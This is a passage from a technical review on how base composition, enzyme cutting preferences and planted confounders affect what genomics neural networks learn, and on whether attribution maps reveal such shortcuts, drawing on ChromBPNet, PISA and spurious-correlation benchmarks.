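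The most direct evidence comes from test-tube experiments, where there are no nucleosomes or differences in accessibility. *A widespread role of the motif environment in transcription factor binding* (Dror, Golan and colleagues, 2015) analysed experiments that expose a factor to a pool of random DNA and repeatedly select the molecules it binds. It compared bound and unbound molecules that contained the same motif. Of 239 factors, 138 preferred AT-rich surroundings and 49 preferred GC-rich ones, and related factors tended to have the same preference. A technical bias common to all the experiments would have pushed every factor in the same direction, so it can't explain both preferences.

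Dror and colleagues found similar preferences in cells. They compared bound and unbound motifs within open chromatin for 56 factors, and GC content differed by an average of 4.3 percentage points. That is less than half the roughly ten-point rise that Faltejsková and colleagues measured approaching typical binding sites. The two studies used different factors and methods, but the gap suggests that much of the GC difference in an ordinary dataset is between open and closed DNA rather than between bound and unbound motifs.

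In the laboratory, they also altered the DNA around one binding site for the factor MITF. The site is a strong copy of the MITF motif, and it lies between two weak copies in a sequence from a human promoter. Mutating the weak copies had little effect on binding, while replacing every G and C around the strong copy with A or T sharply reduced it. This is good evidence that the surroundings matter, but it comes from a single sequence. The replacement also changed the bases right next to the motif, so those specific bases, rather than the overall composition, could be responsible.

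In *Massively parallel in vivo enhancer assay* (2013), White and colleagues tested 1,300 sequences bound by the factor Crx and 3,000 control sequences in living mouse retinas, outside their normal place in the genome. Bound sequences switched on a reporter gene, while unbound ones with as many Crx motifs did not rise above background. According to the review *The Genetic and Mechanistic Basis for Variation in Gene Regulation*, segments of just 84 bases were enough to separate the two in most cases. High local GC content also strongly distinguished bound from unbound motifs across the genome. The experiment shows that the local sequence matters, but not that its GC content is the reason, because the segments could also differ in other ways, such as in their sites for Crx's partners.

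GC content alone usually has a small effect. In Dror and colleagues' work, a model that used only the GC content around a motif reached an average AUC of 0.58 in cells and 0.54 in the test tube. A real preference of this size could not explain an AUC of 0.9. SP1 and YY1 were easier to predict, with AUCs of at least 0.8, but those results came from a model that also used predicted DNA shape and the similarity of the surrounding sequence to the motif.

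### CpGs, chromatin and nucleosomes

Composition could also affect binding indirectly, by changing how the cell packages its DNA. A known mechanism involves CpGs. *CpG Islands Recruit a Histone H3 Lysine 36 Demethylase* found that the protein KDM2A binds directly to CpGs that lack methyl groups and occupies 90% of CpG islands, whether or not the nearby gene is active. There, it removes a chemical mark from histones, the proteins that make up nucleosomes.

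In *Synthetic CpG islands reveal DNA sequence determinants of chromatin structure*, Wachter, Quante and colleagues (2014) inserted artificial sequences into mouse stem cells. DNA rich in CpGs and in G and C overall acquired, by default, a combination of activating and repressive marks typical of many islands in these cells. CpG density wasn't enough on its own, because the cells always added methyl groups to the inserted DNA when the CpGs were in AT-rich surroundings. Since the researchers designed the sequences, this is strong evidence that composition can influence chromatin.

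Krebs, Dessus-Babus and colleagues (2014), in *High-throughput engineering of a mammalian genome reveals building principles of methylation states*, found a smaller role for composition. They inserted hundreds of sequence variants at one site in mouse stem cells and measured their methylation. Transcription factor binding sites were the main influence on whether a sequence stayed unmethylated, while CpG density alone had only a minor influence. Tests of designed mutants confirmed this. The two studies measured partly different outcomes, but both found that CpG density by itself is not enough.

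*Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* describes a similar limit for gene activity. The researchers inserted a human gene with its bases in reverse order, which creates many CpGs by turning every GC into a CG. The inserted DNA was mostly silent and had a repressive mark in its CpG-rich parts. Deleting a base from every CpG removed the mark from those parts, but the DNA remained silent. CpGs therefore affected the mark but did not determine whether the sequence was active.

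In yeast, GC content seems to have a larger effect on foreign DNA. Meneu, Chapard and colleagues (2025) studied bacterial DNA inside yeast cells. According to the Institut Pasteur, DNA with a GC content close to yeast's became very active and mixed with the yeast chromosomes, whereas DNA with a low GC content stayed silent in a separate compact globule. The bacterial sequences also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence about composition alone than Wachter's designed sequences.

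The link with nucleosomes is harder to interpret because nucleosomes tend to form on GC-rich DNA, which should make it less accessible. *G+C content dominates intrinsic nucleosome occupancy* (Tillo and Hughes, 2009) used 14 simple sequence features to predict where nucleosomes form, and GC content was among the most important. *High Nucleosome Occupancy Is Encoded at Human Regulatory Sequences* found that nucleosomes form more readily on human promoters and enhancers than on average DNA, the opposite of the pattern in yeast. In nearly all cases, these regions also had more nucleosomes in living cells.

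However, the nucleosomes on CpG islands may be easier to displace. *Retention of the Native Epigenome in Purified Mammalian Chromatin* reports that purified chromatin lost more histones where GC content was higher, especially at CpG islands. *Chromatin Organization in Sperm* found that base composition predicts the average positions of nucleosomes around genes very well in human sperm but not in T cells, probably because transcription and other proteins move the nucleosomes in T cells. A network that links high GC content to accessibility may therefore have learned a real regularity, but the affinity of nucleosomes for GC-rich DNA does not explain it.

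### How researchers choose negatives now

Krützfeldt's gkm-SVM and Zheng's networks are old for this field, but later work supports their main lesson. In *How negative sampling shapes the performance of transcription factor binding site prediction*, Tourne, De Waele and colleagues (2026) trained a newer, deliberately simple convolutional design with several kinds of negatives for 119 combinations of factor and cell line, some of them reserved for tuning. They then tested all the models on the same demanding task of telling bound sites from 101-base stretches that were accessible in the same cells but not bound by the factor.

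| Negatives in training | AUC on the same kind of negatives | AUC on accessible, unbound DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shuffles | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Dinucleotide shuffles | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Sites of other factors in the same cells | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| DNA 101 to 200 bases away | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Genomic, matched in GC content and repeats | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accessible, unbound DNA | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The models trained on dinucleotide shuffles did about as well as a plain scan with JASPAR weight matrices. Tourne and colleagues recommend matched genomic negatives when no accessibility data are available, and they advise checking results on accessible, unbound DNA wherever possible. Matched genomic negatives gave the best model in 593 of 690 comparisons, but almost never for CTCF.

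Matching on GC content is now common. *mLS-GKM* (2026) used negatives matched in GC content and repeats for 333 ChIP-seq datasets. ChromBPNet, a network that predicts accessibility, includes a tool for selecting GC-matched inaccessible regions, and *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* used it to choose control sequences. Scrambled negatives are still used in promoter prediction. *Optimizing genomic language models for promoter prediction* made its negatives by dividing each promoter into 25 pieces and scrambling eight. A network could do well on that task by detecting the scrambled pieces, without learning how promoters differ from the rest of the genome.

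Stricter matching can make the negative labels misleading. Tourne and colleagues warn that the factor may bind a genomic sequence closely resembling a bound site in another cell type, so the negative label reflects closed chromatin rather than an unsuitable sequence. Matching can also be incomplete: their software, the same package whose matching Krützfeldt criticised, found a negative for a little over 78% of the positives on average. If the unmatched positives were mainly the most GC-rich ones, some difference in composition could have remained.

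The best choice of negatives also depends on what the model is for. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the version without GC matching may suit someone who only wants accurate predictions for a medical variant, but they prefer the open-chromatin version for learning what interacts with the factor. In Tourne and colleagues' tests on one cell line, models trained on matched genomic negatives also predicted the binding of other factors well, while models trained to reject other factors' sites predicted that binding at close to chance. To the extent that a network predicts other factors' sites as well as it predicts its own factor's, its accuracy can't come from its own factor's motif, even if that motif is prominent in the attribution map.

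Using accessible, unbound DNA as negatives does not necessarily remove composition as a clue either. Tourne's team describe no GC matching for these negatives, and Dror and colleagues found that GC content differed by up to 12 percentage points between bound and unbound motifs within open chromatin. Zheng's strictest version, which matches motif strength, GC content and openness, is the more demanding design for studying what the surroundings contribute.

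## Enzyme preferences in chromatin experiments that look like sequence signals

Most experiments that map chromatin use an enzyme to cut DNA, and these enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others. This preference can distort the signal in every sequence, and choosing better negatives doesn't correct it. A network that predicts the signal at each base can learn the preference. Its attribution map may then show a recurring pattern that is real in the data but unrelated to transcription factors.

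### How the enzymes enter the data

In DNase-seq, the enzyme DNase I cuts exposed DNA, and researchers sequence the cut ends. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, which cuts exposed DNA and attaches short known sequences called adapters. Many cuts in a region mean the DNA there is accessible. A small gap in the cuts, called a footprint, can mean a bound protein shields the DNA. MNase-seq uses micrococcal nuclease (MNase) to digest the DNA between nucleosomes, so the ends of the surviving fragments mark the nucleosomes' edges.

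An enzyme's cutting preference can look like a protein's footprint. Suppose four neighbouring positions are equally exposed, but the enzyme cuts the outer two four times as readily as the inner two. Each outer position then gets 40% of the cuts, and each inner position gets 10%. An enzyme with no preference could produce the same percentages if a protein covered the inner two positions.

MNase strongly prefers to cut AT-rich DNA. *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data* (Chung, Dunkel and colleagues, 2010) found that this preference, combined with selecting fragments by length, biases nucleosome maps and especially the models that predict nucleosomes from sequence. The paper called for re-examining whether DNA sequence is a major determinant of nucleosome positions in cells. Some of the reported affinity of nucleosomes for GC-rich DNA may therefore result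 from MNase's cutting preference.

Early corrections relied on the short DNA sequences at the cut sites. *Controls of Nucleosome Positioning in the Human Genome* used the first and last four bases of each MNase fragment and the bases within three positions of each DNase I cut.

### Tn5's preference in attribution maps

Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, first trained a network without any correction. It takes 2,114 bases as input and predicts the total number of cuts in the central 1,000 (the counts) and their distribution across positions (the profile). The researchers computed separate DeepLIFT maps for the two predictions in 30,000 accessible regions of K562 cells, then ran TF-MoDISco on each set.

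The count maps showed motifs of transcription factors known to be active in these cells, including GATA–TAL, CTCF and SP1. The profile maps mostly showed patterns resembling Tn5's sequence preference, and the transcription factor motifs were rarer and distorted. The same analysis of DNase-seq data found a single pattern from DNase I, again only in the profile maps.

Tn5's preference thus affects where the cuts fall within an accessible region but has little effect on how many there are. Learning this preference is therefore less useful for a network that only classifies regions as open or closed. Dey's network did only this, so Tn5 is an unlikely source of its C-rich cluster.

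Good accuracy on held-out chromosomes did not reveal the problem, because the same enzyme had cut those too. A researcher who saw a recurring pattern with no match in a motif database could easily have reported it as a new motif.

### Learning the bias first

ChromBPNet separates the enzyme from the biology by training two networks in turn:

1. A small network, the bias model, learns to predict cuts in background regions, which have few reads and the same distribution of GC content as the accessible regions. Its prediction at each position depends on only about 81 surrounding bases.
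2. The researchers freeze the bias model and scale its output to the full dataset.
3. A larger network learns whatever the bias model can't explain.

For the profile, the two predictions are multiplied at each position $i$ and rescaled to add up to 1:

$$p_i \propto p_i^{\text{bias}} \times p_i^{\text{TF}}$$

Removing the bias model after training leaves the corrected prediction, $p_i^{\text{TF}}$. In the example with four positions, the bias model would predict 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, and the second network would only have to predict 25% at each position.

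Since DNase I and Tn5 have different preferences, a successful correction should make the two experiments agree better. Pampari and colleagues compared them with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap:

| DNase-seq compared with ATAC-seq in K562 | Distance |
|---|---|
| Measured profiles | 0.81 |
| Predicted profiles, uncorrected | 0.58 |
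| Predicted profiles, corrected | 0.26 |
| Profile attribution maps, uncorrected | 0.15 |
| Profile attribution maps, corrected | 0.10 |

The distance between the profiles fell from 0.81 to 0.58 because the network smoothed out noise, and only the further fall to 0.26 came from the correction. Flattening both profiles would also have lowered the distance, but the correction kept some real differences. After correction, DNase-seq footprints (25–35 bases) were still narrower than ATAC-seq footprints (35–40 bases).

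In GM12878 cells, TF-MoDISco no longer found any Tn5 patterns in the profile maps after correction. Instead, it found the motifs of transcription factors that are important in these cells, consistent with the count maps. At one CTCF site, the corrected map also showed two weak repressive motifs that could not be made out before.

The most convincing test used a GATA1 motif, which should leave no footprint in GM12878 cells because they don't make GATA factors. Pampari and colleagues ran the test with a version of global importance analysis that averages predicted profiles. The uncorrected predictions showed a footprint identical to the bias model's, while the corrected ones showed none. Without the correction, a researcher could have found a plausible footprint for a protein absent from the cells.

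Two older correction methods, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, removed only part of the bias in the same tests. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TOBIAS, because its corrected data contain negative values that the researchers had to transform before training a network on them. But TOBIAS's bias estimates also did worse when the researchers built them directly into ChromBPNet.

### When the bias model learns too much or too little

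Some background regions may be weakly accessible and bound by transcription factors. A bias model trained on these regions can learn real motifs. It then accounts for signal that the second network would otherwise learn, so these motifs become weaker in the corrected map, and the correction could remove a real footprint along with the false ones.

To prevent this, Pampari and colleagues exclude background regions with too many reads. They first set the cut-off at 80% of a read count that nearly all accessible regions exceed. They then train a bias model and run TF-MoDISco on its attribution maps. If a transcription factor's motif appears, they lower the cut-off and train again.

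This check works for motifs that researchers can recognise, but it is much weaker for composition. Pampari and colleagues accept bias models that have learned "other low complexity sequence patterns" besides the enzyme's preference, and a diffuse response to GC content might not produce any pattern at all. This is of some concern because the bias model's predicted counts correlated with the measured counts at 0.60 in background regions, but at −0.16 in accessible ones. Pampari and colleagues attribute the 0.60 correlation to Tn5's preference. Composition could also contribute, since the model averages over the whole region to predict its count.

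A bias model that learns too little of Tn5's preference can add a GC signal to the motifs, which a reader could mistake for a preference of the transcription factors themselves. Pampari and colleagues trained a bias model on naked DNA, which is purified DNA without nucleosomes. Tn5's preference there differed from its preference in chromatin, so the correction was incomplete and the motifs found afterwards were contaminated with a strong G and C signal. A bias model trained on chromatin from another cell line, HepG2, avoided this.

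### PISA and the two ends of a nucleosome

ChromBPNet's approach is difficult to apply to MNase-seq because nucleosomes cover most of the genome, leaving few regions where the enzyme's preference acts alone. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the enzyme's preference from the effect of nucleosomes within the same data.

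Their method, pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA), calculates how much the base at position $i$ contributes to the prediction at position $j$, written $P_{i \to j}$. An ordinary attribution map combines a base's effects on all output positions into one score, while PISA keeps a separate score for each pair of input and output positions. The team's software, BPReveal, trains such networks and computes these scores.

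In a PISA grid, an enzyme's preference appears as a narrow diagonal band, because a base affects cutting only nearby. A motif that opens chromatin appears as a long stripe. One test used ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos and examined an enhancer with three motifs for the factor Zelda. In the uncorrected network, the diagonal band overshadowed the motifs' stripes, one of which spanned about 800 bases. After a ChromBPNet-style correction, only the stripes remained.

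In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that PISA is just DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, without the usual final summation. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the computation is trivial but said that the idea and its uses are new. Skipping the summation reveals effects that ordinary maps hide. For example, a repeat of C and A lowered the predicted accessibility at its centre and raised it on both sides, and these effects cancelled out in the ordinary count map.

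For MNase-seq, the team trained a network on yeast data to predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately. A base that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, whereas a base that attracts or repels MNase affects only the end next to it. For a base $i$ near the left end, subtracting one contribution from the other therefore leaves the bias:

$$P^{\text{left}}_{i \to j} - P^{\text{right}}_{i \to j+179} = P^{\text{bias}}_{i \to j}$$

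The offset of 179 bases is close to the average fragment length. If a base contributes 0.9 to the left end and 0.2 to the right end, the method assigns 0.2 to the nucleosome and 0.7 to the enzyme. The researchers kept only differences within 13 bases of the diagonal, summed them for each position to get a bias track, and trained a bias model on it. The rest of the procedure followed ChromBPNet.

To measure the remaining bias, they averaged the contributions at each distance between base and output and took the height of the peak near the cut site. The *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* (2026) gives these heights:

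| Correction | Height of the bias peak |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Bias model trained on naked DNA | 0.23 |
| seqOutBias, a statistical tool | 0.07 |
| Bias model derived from PISA | 0.03 |

McAnany and colleagues told the reviewers that the naked-DNA correction was "hardly better than no bias correction at all", but by their own measure it removed about three quarters of the peak. seqOutBias came close to the new method, so it may be good enough when making a PISA grid for many regions would take too much compute.

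The correction also made the motifs easier to interpret. The uncorrected network had learned biologically relevant motifs, but they were hard to tell apart from the many bias patterns. None of the 40 patterns from the bias model resembled a biologically relevant motif, and the most frequent ones were transitions from AT-rich to GC-rich DNA. The corrected network gave motifs for the yeast factors Abf1 and Reb1, a CGCG motif, runs of A, and CG-rich sequences, all of which were already known to affect nucleosomes.

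The subtraction assumes that the biological signal is the same at both ends. A reviewer pointed out that partly unwrapped nucleosomes would violate this assumption and let biological signal leak into the bias track. In response, the team trained bias models only on regions with very uniform fragment lengths and saw no difference. They also varied the offset. When it was wrong by more than about five bases, the bias model began to pick up a pattern around gene starts, though the corrected predictions there remained good.

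The researchers then used the corrected network to design mutations that would move nucleosomes at one yeast promoter. They tested three of the designs in living cells, and two worked as predicted. The best-documented design moved a nucleosome mainly by creating a new Abf1 site, so it supports what the network had learned about that motif but doesn't test the network's response to composition.

### Could GC content be corrected in the same way?

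Both corrections require data in which the enzyme's effect can be isolated. ChromBPNet uses background regions, and PISA uses the difference between the two ends of a fragment. There is no obvious way to isolate the effect of GC content on the measurement, because GC content may also affect binding and nucleosomes.

One could easily build a version of ChromBPNet whose first model uses only GC content, but that model would also absorb the effect of any motif correlated with GC content. In the constructed example, sequences with the motif have a GC content of 0.60 and a logit of 3, while sequences without it have a GC content of 0.50 and a logit of −3. The first model can fit this difference perfectly with a GC coefficient of 60 instead of the true 40, leaving no effect for the motif. Training it only on sequences without the motif, at several GC levels, would recover the coefficient of 40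 and leave the motif's effect of 2 for the second model. Even then, the coefficient of 40 could include both laboratory bias and biology.

Neither background regions nor the two-ended subtraction can separate those two parts. Composition can influence nucleosomes in background regions too. If the GC content of a whole region affects both ends of a fragment equally, the subtraction leaves that effect in the biological signal, whatever its cause. ChromBPNet's bias model might instead learn part of that effect and remove it.

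A network has some chance of separating enzyme bias from a biological effect of the same sequence when the two have different shapes in the read profile. CA repeats, for example, are part of Tn5's preference and also seem to have a real effect on accessibility. McAnany and colleagues found a spike in ATAC-seq reads when they averaged over all CA repeats, but a slight dip at the repeats that their corrected network had marked as important. Those repeats were selected using the network itself, so the dip is not independent confirmation of the biological effect. A general preference for G and C has no comparable shape that a network could use to separate it from biology.

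Copying DNA before sequencing can favour some base compositions over others. The agreement between corrected ATAC-seq and DNase-seq can't rule out such a bias, because both experiments involve copying and sequencing. Researchers could estimate the bias by putting known amounts of DNA with different GC contents through the same steps, which would justify subtracting it from the GC effect. To find out whether the rest of the effect is biological, they would have to change the composition of DNA inside cells, as Wachter and colleagues did with their artificial CpG-rich sequences.

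## Experiments in which the rule or the confounder was planted

With real DNA, researchers can't check an attribution map against the correct answer because they don't know for certain what the network learned. Some therefore build datasets in which they decide what separates the classes. This determines what a network can learn, but if two planted features both predict the label, the network can use either one, so a good experiment also checks which one it uses.

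### Simulated DNA with planted motifs

In the simplest design, the positives are random sequences with a motif inserted at a random position, and the negatives lack the motif. Zheng and colleagues tested their version of Grad-CAM on such data, using the motif of the transcription factor TAL1 in 1,000-base sequences, and it did well. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, suspect that the task was too easy. The core of the motif, CAGATG, has only six bases, and the network didn't have to distinguish it from similar motifs, so a single filter in the first layer could probably recognise it.

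This suits Grad-CAM, which gives each filter $k$ one weight, the average of its gradient over all $L$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{k,i}}$$

Here $A_{k,i}$ is the filter's activity at position $i$. Suppose the gradient is 1 at the central 100 of 400 positions and 0 elsewhere. The weight is then 0.25 everywhere, so a motif at the edge looks as important as one in the centre. This error doesn't matter if the motif has the same effect everywhere, as in the TAL1 data, but real motifs often have effects that depend on their position and neighbours.

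To make the data more realistic, Prakash and colleagues started with 400-base accessible regions from five human cell lines. The negatives were regions accessible only in other cell types. They then rebuilt each sequence:

1. They searched for motifs enriched in the positives and located the copies in both classes.
2. They shuffled each positive, keeping its dinucleotide counts, and put its motif copies back in their original places.
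3. For each negative, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive to make a background, then inserted the negative's own motif copies.
4. They scanned the results for further motifs that the shuffling had created by chance.

The networks now had to learn which combinations and positions of motifs make a sequence positive. The pretrained designs DeepSEA Beluga and Basset reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.77 to 0.81, respectively. The researchers compared 19 variants of attribution methods by how well the scores separated motif positions from other positions. DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. The Grad-CAM methods did poorly, especially on the DeepSEA design, whose first-layer filters are only 8 bases long, compared with 19 in Basset.

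Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than multiplying the gradient by the input. A likely reason is that the path from the reference to the input passes through mixtures of bases that the network never saw in training. Along this path, the output sometimes moved away from its final value.

The benchmark counts every planted copy as important, whether or not the network uses it. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that mutagenesis may have lost points for correctly giving low scores to copies without an effect. They also found that DeepLIFT worked best with about 20 shuffled references per sequence. That is a good setting for finding motifs, but the result comes from data in which composition hardly differed between the classes. The third step had removed the GC imbalance because it can confound interpretation, so the benchmark couldn't penalise shuffled references for hiding a composition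 signal.

### Checking whether a network recovered the rule

*seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) is software that generates sequences from rules, trains networks on them and compares the attribution maps with the planted positions. A sequence's class can depend on which motifs it contains, their order or their spacing. With enough examples, all the small networks tested came close to perfect classification, but some needed more data than others. Adding batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, raised the requirement by up to 100,000 examples. The version with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, needed the least data and put the most attribution on the planted positions.

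They then tested whether a result from simulation would hold on real data. The simulation placed the motifs of SOX2 and POU5F1, two factors that bind side by side, zero to three bases apart. One network had 11-base filters, long enough to cover the pair, while the other was not designed around motifs. The first did better on both the simulated sequences and real ChIP-seq data. Its integrated-gradients maps fell almost exclusively on the two motifs, unlike those of the other network. This is encouraging, but the evidence that it relied on the motifs comes from the maps themselves.

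None of the published rules in *seqgra* included a difference in GC content between classes. All the backgrounds had the base frequencies of the human genome, about 41% G and C, although the software can give each class its own background. Counting Gs and Cs would therefore have helped a network very little, because only the few bases in the motifs could make one class richer in GC than another.

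Attribution maps can be noisy even when the motifs were planted. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes the motifs in typical attribution maps as noisy and fragile. The team compared several ways of extracting motifs on simulated and real datasets. TF-MoDISco recovered many of the relevant motifs from the maps, but it also returned duplicates and many patterns that matched no relevant motif. Such a pattern could be an undiscovered motif only in real data, because the designers of simulated data know which motifs they planted. The comparison favoured the team's own network, which they designed so that each filter holds one motif.

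Attribution maps can expose a problem in the data that the experiment's designers had not suspected. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) planted one motif of an RNA-binding protein in each sequence, then examined the test sequences on which its network was least certain. Integrated gradients highlighted a second motif, belonging to another protein, that had arisen in the background by chance. This happens often with short motifs. A given six-base word occurs in about 22% of random 1,000-base sequences, compared with 0.1% for a ten-base word. The team therefore switched to the longer motifs of transcription factors. The maps had exposed a short pattern in one place, whereas base composition is a property of the whole sequence.

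Newer benchmarks still focus on motifs. To test *BaGGLS* (2025), a statistical method for finding interactions between features, the researchers simulated DNA whose label depended on a set of motifs. They trained five shallow networks, which reached an average AUC of 0.91, and checked how often the known interaction appeared among the 20 strongest effects. The candidates were matches to 755 JASPAR motifs, so overall GC content could not appear among those effects, however much a network used it.

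These benchmarks can show that a method finds motifs when the network has to use them. But none of them includes a GC difference planted alongside a motif, so they can't test whether a map would weight the two correctly.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted confounders in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, so that a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background marked one class. In one version of the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the tag appeared on every image of a child before puberty.

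They also verified that the networks used the signal by adding it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction changed to the marked class. A network counted as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. Like the insertion experiments with RNA, this check measures the signal's effect without using a map.

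The team tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their rule of thumb was that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

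| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and the correct map, with the signal in the image | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal networks, without the signal in the image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks, with the signal in the image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row is for a viewer who knows the signal and examines an image that contains it. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The second row is for a viewer who doesn't know the signal and looks at ordinary images. Most of these values are low, so the maps of the two networks differed, but a viewer with only one network would have no reason to connect its map with a hospital tag.

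In the third row, even normal networks produced maps that partly highlighted the tag when an image contained it, although adding the tag rarely changed their predictions. A highlighted feature is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless maps from a network that ignores the feature look different.

The size of the gap between tag and blur is uncertain. Another set of results in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur and 0.62 to 0.92 for the tag. These results have an undefined name that seems to refer to the same comparison as the first row. By those numbers, the two signals would be almost equally easy to detect. Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusion on the lower values and cite earlier work that also found attribution methods ineffective for signals that are hard to see.

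### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other.

Both groups gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Participants thus became less confident but did not reject the models, even when they knew what kind of problem to expect. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the signals and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag". TCAV can only test the concepts that someone supplies.

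Many genomics researchers resemble the informed group when the confounder is GC content, because tool builders have warned about it for years. They are closer to the uninformed group for confounders such as the difference in sequence length in the human origin data. However, Koo and colleagues noticed the GC bias at the 3′ end of RNAs in their maps, even though it was also unexpected.

### Why blur resembles GC content more than a tag does

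A tag has a location and a recognisable shape, much like a motif. If a map puts all its attribution on the signal, the signal's pixels average 100 times the image-wide average when they cover 1% of the image, but only 2.5 times when they cover 40%. GC content covers the whole sequence, so there is no background that the network ignores and no region stands out.

Like GC content, blur is a property of many inputs together, so neither can be judged from a single base or pixel. The comparison is imperfect because the team blurred only the background, and because blur depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas GC content is a simple count. A change in overall brightness would be a closer match.

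In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted several kinds of signal in photographs of birds. They first assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted them, and then altered part of each positive image with blur, noise, a watermark or a change in brightness or hue. A network could beat guessing only by using the altered region. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so a correct attribution map should have put nearly all its attribution on that region. The best method, SHAP, put 69% there on average, while the region covered 40% of the image. No method did well on every signal.

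Their experiment with text is even closer to the base-composition case, because the deciding signal was a common short word spread through the whole text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these words. Yet articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

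### Information that people can't see in the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged both the measurements and the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues. In their tests on simple shapes, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table above, compared with 1.000 for the ideal map. Adebayo's team had found similarities near zero for pairs of random images. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of images and maps, which makes the rule of thumb for weak and moderate similarity hard to rely on.

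Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to classify maps by whether they came from a spurious network. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and set aside 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Planted signal | Accuracy of the classifier that reads the maps |
|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% |
| Noise added to every pixel | 72% |

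Even when the noise covered the whole image, the maps contained information about whether the network relied on it. The accuracy was 86% for marked-class images with no added noise. The researchers conclude that people often cannot see this information.

The same approach could work for GC content, but it would require many networks whose reliance on GC is already known. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the signal it was then tested on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a confounder nobody had thought of.

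*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to the maps and includes a brightness change that is the closest analogue to GC content. The researchers trained networks to tell 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they made the same changes equally often in both classes, so brightness did not help the networks tell the classes apart.

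| Training data | AUC on confounded images | AUC on balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No change in brightness | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The networks trained on confounded data lost about 70% of their advantage over guessing when brightness no longer predicted the class, but their attribution maps showed almost no sign that they relied on brightness. Clark and colleagues measured how much of the attribution went to lightness rather than hue or saturation. With four of the five attribution methods, lightness's share depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and it was about the same whether or not the network had learned to exploit brightness. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness a larger share in altered images only when the network was trained on the confounded data.

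Their other experiment used a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. Pixels under the watermark received about twice the average attribution, even in networks trained without watermarked images. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure. When the team compared the confounded and balanced networks, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation.

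Part of the reason is that bright pixels have large numerical values. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the large values, several methods gave the watermark less attribution instead of more. This bias should be weaker for DNA, because one-hot encoding represents every base with a single 1. DNA studies still need a control, because a map that marks a motif is more convincing if the map of a network that can't have learned the motif doesn't mark it.

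### Sorting maps to find shortcuts

Comparing thousands of maps might reveal what a single map doesn't show. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters the maps of many inputs, in the hope that each cluster shows a different strategy of the network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on images with little data and a confounder that almost always matched the label. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when the confounder and label disagreed in very few examples.

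The two researchers also compared five methods for correcting a network that relies on a confounder. Four of these require a group label for each example, such as "dog with watermark", so the researchers tested them both with the true groups and with groups found by SpRAy. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the one method that doesn't need groups, gave the most consistent results. It changes images slightly so that the network's prediction flips, then adds the changed images to the training data.

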